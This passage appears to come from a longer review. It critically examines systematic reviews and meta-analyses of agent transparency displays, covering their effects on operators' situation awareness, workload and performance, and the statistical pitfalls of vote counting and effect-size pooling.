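Van de Merwe and colleagues searched much more widely, looking in three databases for experiments on transparency displays, whatever model the displays used. They followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for documenting how reviewers find and exclude studies. The search returned 1,714 records. They removed 139 duplicates, screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining 1,575, read 59 papers in full and kept 17.

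Each study had to compare degrees of transparency in a safety-critical setting and report awareness, workload or performance. The review appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024, but its search ended in January 2021, so it predates most of the Recommender experiments, as well as the experiments with navigators and Army aviators.

The reviewers accepted only peer-reviewed papers and excluded technical reports. This rule kept out the Army report by Boyce and colleagues, in which no single awareness probe showed a significant difference. Peer review is a reasonable filter for quality, but null results are often harder to publish in journals, so the rule may make transparency look more effective than it is.

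Twelve of the 17 studies (71%) used non-expert participants, typically students or local residents. Four used experts, but in two of those the experts were car drivers, so only two studies tested people with professional training (nuclear operators and airline pilots). Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

The studies also reported their statistics so unevenly that van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool them. Instead, they recorded whether each outcome improved, worsened or stayed the same, and looked for patterns by type of task. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* found that, of the seven factors it examined, task type had the strongest association with situation awareness, which gives some independent support for sorting by task.

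### Results by type of task

In six of the 17 studies, operators responded to an agent's proposals. Three of these found that operators made more accurate decisions with greater transparency, and none found a change in workload. The effect on speed was unclear, since operators responded faster in two studies, slower in one and equally fast in another. With greater transparency, people acting as air traffic controllers allowed fewer conflicts between aircraft. Airline pilots checked the agent's proposed diversions less often, which saves time if the proposals are good but could let a bad one through.

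In five studies, operators supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a moderately positive pattern across these studies, with better situation awareness, lower workload and better performance, but the third nuclear experiment and the ground robot study did not fit it.

In the remaining six studies, operators only monitored, so few recorded any performance. The results were mixed. Workload fell in one study, in which an automated wingman told a pilot that it intended to support her. This may have reassured her, but it is a different kind of information from the reasons for a decision.

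Nine of the 17 studies measured awareness. The table gives their results.

| Agent | Task | Awareness with more transparency | Workload with more transparency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helicopter crew's planning agent (Roth and colleagues) | Proposals | Better on SAGAT, unchanged on SART | Unchanged |
| Drones that showed their flight paths (2014) | Supervising | Better | Lower |
| Drones that sent text messages (2015) | Supervising | Better | Lower |
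| Nuclear plant automation (three experiments) | Supervising | Better in the second experiment only, on SART | Lower in the first two, unchanged in the third |
| Ground robot (Guznov and colleagues) | Supervising | Unchanged | Higher |
| Squad robot, 2015 | Monitoring | Unchanged | No increase reported |
| Squad robot, 2017 | Monitoring | Better comprehension and projection | Ratings unchanged, longer fixations |
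| Squad robot, 2020 | Monitoring | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Self-driving car | Monitoring | Unchanged | No increase reported |

### Better awareness without more work

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that when operators respond to proposals or supervise an agent, transparency has a promising effect on situation awareness and performance "without the cost of added mental workload".

For proposals, the evidence supports the claim about performance but not the claim about awareness. Only Roth and colleagues measured awareness in a task with proposals, and their two measures gave different results. The reviewers acknowledge in the body of the paper that this is too little data for a conclusion, but the abstract omits this caveat.

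The case is stronger for supervision, since four of the five studies measured awareness and three of those found some improvement. However, two of the three came from the same drone research programme. The third was the set of three nuclear experiments, which measured awareness by self-rating and found an improvement in only one experiment. The ground robot study is an exception to the claim about workload.

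Only two of the 17 studies found higher workload, and both results are ambiguous. In the ground robot study, the increase came mainly from the physical demand scale, and in the 2017 squad robot study, it came from longer fixations.

The table does offer some support for the reviewers' conclusion. Operators did not rate their workload higher in any of the five studies that found a gain in awareness. The later experiment with navigators, in van de Merwe's thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, fits the same pattern.

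Experiments outside the review are less encouraging. None of the 17 studies used fighter pilots, so the review did not include the 2014 experiment in which pilots reported slightly more work with the fullest display. In an experiment by Bond that used a fishing task, participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased, while their awareness and performance did not change.

The best test of the whole claim is a study that measures awareness, workload and performance in the same people, as five of the 17 did. Results were broadly favourable for the drones with text messages, the helicopter agent (if judged by SAGAT) and the first two nuclear experiments. The 2020 squad robot experiment found no effect on any of the three measures. With the ground robot, workload rose and neither awareness nor performance improved, and in the third nuclear experiment operators detected fewer deviations.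 These results are a reasonable basis for trying a transparency display, but not for assuming that it has no drawbacks for operators.

### Why counting significant results misleads

In the table, five studies favour transparency and four do not. Drawing a conclusion from that tally, a method called vote counting, works badly when studies are small.

Suppose a fuller display improves awareness by half a standard deviation, and nine experiments each test it on two groups of 18 people. Each experiment then has about a 30% chance of producing a significant result (its power). On average, only 2.7 of the nine will produce one, and there is a 90% chance that most will not. A reader who simply counts significant results will probably conclude that the display does not work, although it works in every experiment.

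More studies make the problem worse. With 99 such experiments, we would expect about 30 successes, and a majority in favour would be practically impossible. Averaging the results of the nine experiments works far better. It would estimate the improvement at around 0.5 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 wide and well above zero.

Vote counting can also exaggerate an effect. If a display did nothing, a single test would give a false positive in its favour about 2.5% of the time. But a study with four displays and three levels of awareness allows many comparisons. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such false positive would be about 22%, or about two studies in nine. Five studies found gains, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them unless many null results went unpublished. Even so, the tally suggests only that some displays help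 in some comparisons, and doesn't show by how much.

The same weakness that can hide a gain in awareness can also hide an increase in workload, so the count for workload makes transparency look better than it should. If ten studies each had a 20% chance of detecting a real but modest increase in workload, about two would detect it, which matches the number that did. The studies that found lower workload are better evidence against a general increase than the ones that found no change.

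Reviewers also have to decide what counts as an improvement. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that decision accuracy improved in an experiment that used an agent called the Recommender. This is very probably the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, in which, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, people became worse at telling good advice from bad.

Both descriptions could be true. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time. With the basic display, people accept 80% of good advice and reject 70% of bad advice, so 78% of their decisions are correct. With the fuller display, they accept 88% of good advice and reject 50% of bad advice. Their accuracy rises to about 80% because most of the advice is good, but their sensitivity (*d′*), which measures how well they tell good advice from bad, falls from 1.37 to 1.18. A single arrow in a table cannot show both changes, and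 the loss of sensitivity matters more if the agent's rare errors are dangerous.

### How many studies there really are

The tally also depends on what counts as one study. The two drone papers may share participants, and counting them as one study changes the result from five gains in awareness out of nine studies to four out of eight. The tally counts the three nuclear experiments as one study because they appeared in one paper, although they used different displays and automation. Counting them separately and the drone papers as one gives four gains out of ten.

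Van de Merwe and colleagues avoided a clearer case of double counting by citing the 2017 squad robot paper but not the 2016 one, which very probably reports the same data.

Overlap between reviews is harder to avoid. At least three of the five studies in Bhaskara's report reappear among the 17, either in the same publication or in a later one that probably uses the same data: Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the second planning agent experiment, and the 2016 squad robot experiment. The evidence in both reviews that reasons improve decisions therefore comes partly from the same participants, so the second review adds less confirmation than it seems to.

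### What the pooled effects show

A meta-analysis avoids vote counting by calculating an effect size for each experiment. The most common measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) carried out the largest such analysis of transparency, covering 81 studies. Short's thesis *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (2026), which Wickens co-supervised, reports their pooled effects for introducing or increasing transparency. Several of these effects are larger than 1, so they cannot be correlations and are presumably standardised differences like *d*.

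| Outcome | All studies | Routine tasks | When the automation fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The drop in errors is very large. If scores follow a normal curve, the average operator using the more transparent display makes fewer errors than about 84% of those using the less transparent one. But if the overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, failures contributed only about 5% of the weight, so the estimate almost entirely describes routine work, although operators need a transparency display most when the agent is wrong.

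Dependence rose about four times as much when the automation failed as in routine tasks, which is the opposite of what good calibration should produce. If operators follow a failing agent more often, they should make more errors, but errors fell. The dependence and error figures probably come from different sets of experiments, since failure conditions carry about a third of the weight in the dependence estimate. Researchers would have to compare dependence and errors in the same experiments to find out whether transparency reduces misuse.

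Combining effect sizes that were calculated in different ways can also inflate a pooled effect. When each person uses both displays, some researchers divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes instead of the standard deviation of the scores. If scores on the two displays have a correlation of 0.8, this turns an effect of 0.50 into 0.79.

### A stricter comparison and a weaker result

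*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) is a more selective meta-analysis, with 46 eligible experiments, all randomised. Rajabiyazdi sorted them by how much the display added, because adding only reasons is a different intervention from adding reasons, predictions and uncertainty together. Sorting them this way partly addresses the problem with cumulative displays.

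In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi analyzed ten studies of task performance with displays that added a single type of information, and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Ten small studies could still have missed a useful benefit, but the result contrasts with the very large drop in errors that Sargent and colleagues report.

The two analyses may disagree because they pooled different things. Sargent and colleagues count raw data and stated confidence as forms of transparency. Their figures also cover any increase in transparency, so they could combine a large effect from a display that added a lot with a small effect from one that added a little. Rajabiyazdi says they did not specify their basis for comparing studies. Her own analysis is easier to interpret, but it had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the studies.

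Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies. The average is then only half of the answer, because a designer also needs to know how far a new display might fall from it. For example, suppose ten studies have an average effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15, and the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

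0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.15,

or about 0.01 to 0.59, so transparency helps on average. The prediction interval, which estimates the range for the effect in a new study, is

0.30 ± 2.31 × √(0.40² + 0.15²),

or about −0.69 to 1.29. The next display could help a great deal or do real harm. Rajabiyazdi makes a similar point about the literature when she concludes that there is little evidence for transparency as a principle that applies across systems.

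The University of Western Australia group's analysis of its own experiments was favourable, and its averages are easier to trust because the experiments used similar tasks. However, the findings apply mainly to choosing between two vehicles.

None of these pooled results settles whether transparency displays raise situation awareness. Twelve of the 46 experiments Rajabiyazdi reviewed measured it, which is a usable number, but she did not pool their results or those of the experiments that measured workload.

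### Reviews of AI advice more generally

Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, describes a similar inconsistency in findings on whether explaining an AI system's outputs improves people's performance. Some of the inconsistency comes from what the studies compare. People given advice with explanations tend to do better than people given no advice, but on average not much better than people given advice alone. Even the basic display in most transparency experiments shows the agent's plan, so these experiments make the second comparison, where a benefit is harder to find.

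There is also little evidence about experts' workload. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles, published since 2018, on controlled experiments in which experts used AI decision support. They found too little research to say how it affects psychological load. They also suggest that a person and an AI system can outperform either alone only if both perform at similar, high levels. If so, a transparency display may do little to improve the performance of a novice who cannot judge the agent's reasons, or of an expert whose agent performs much worse than she does.
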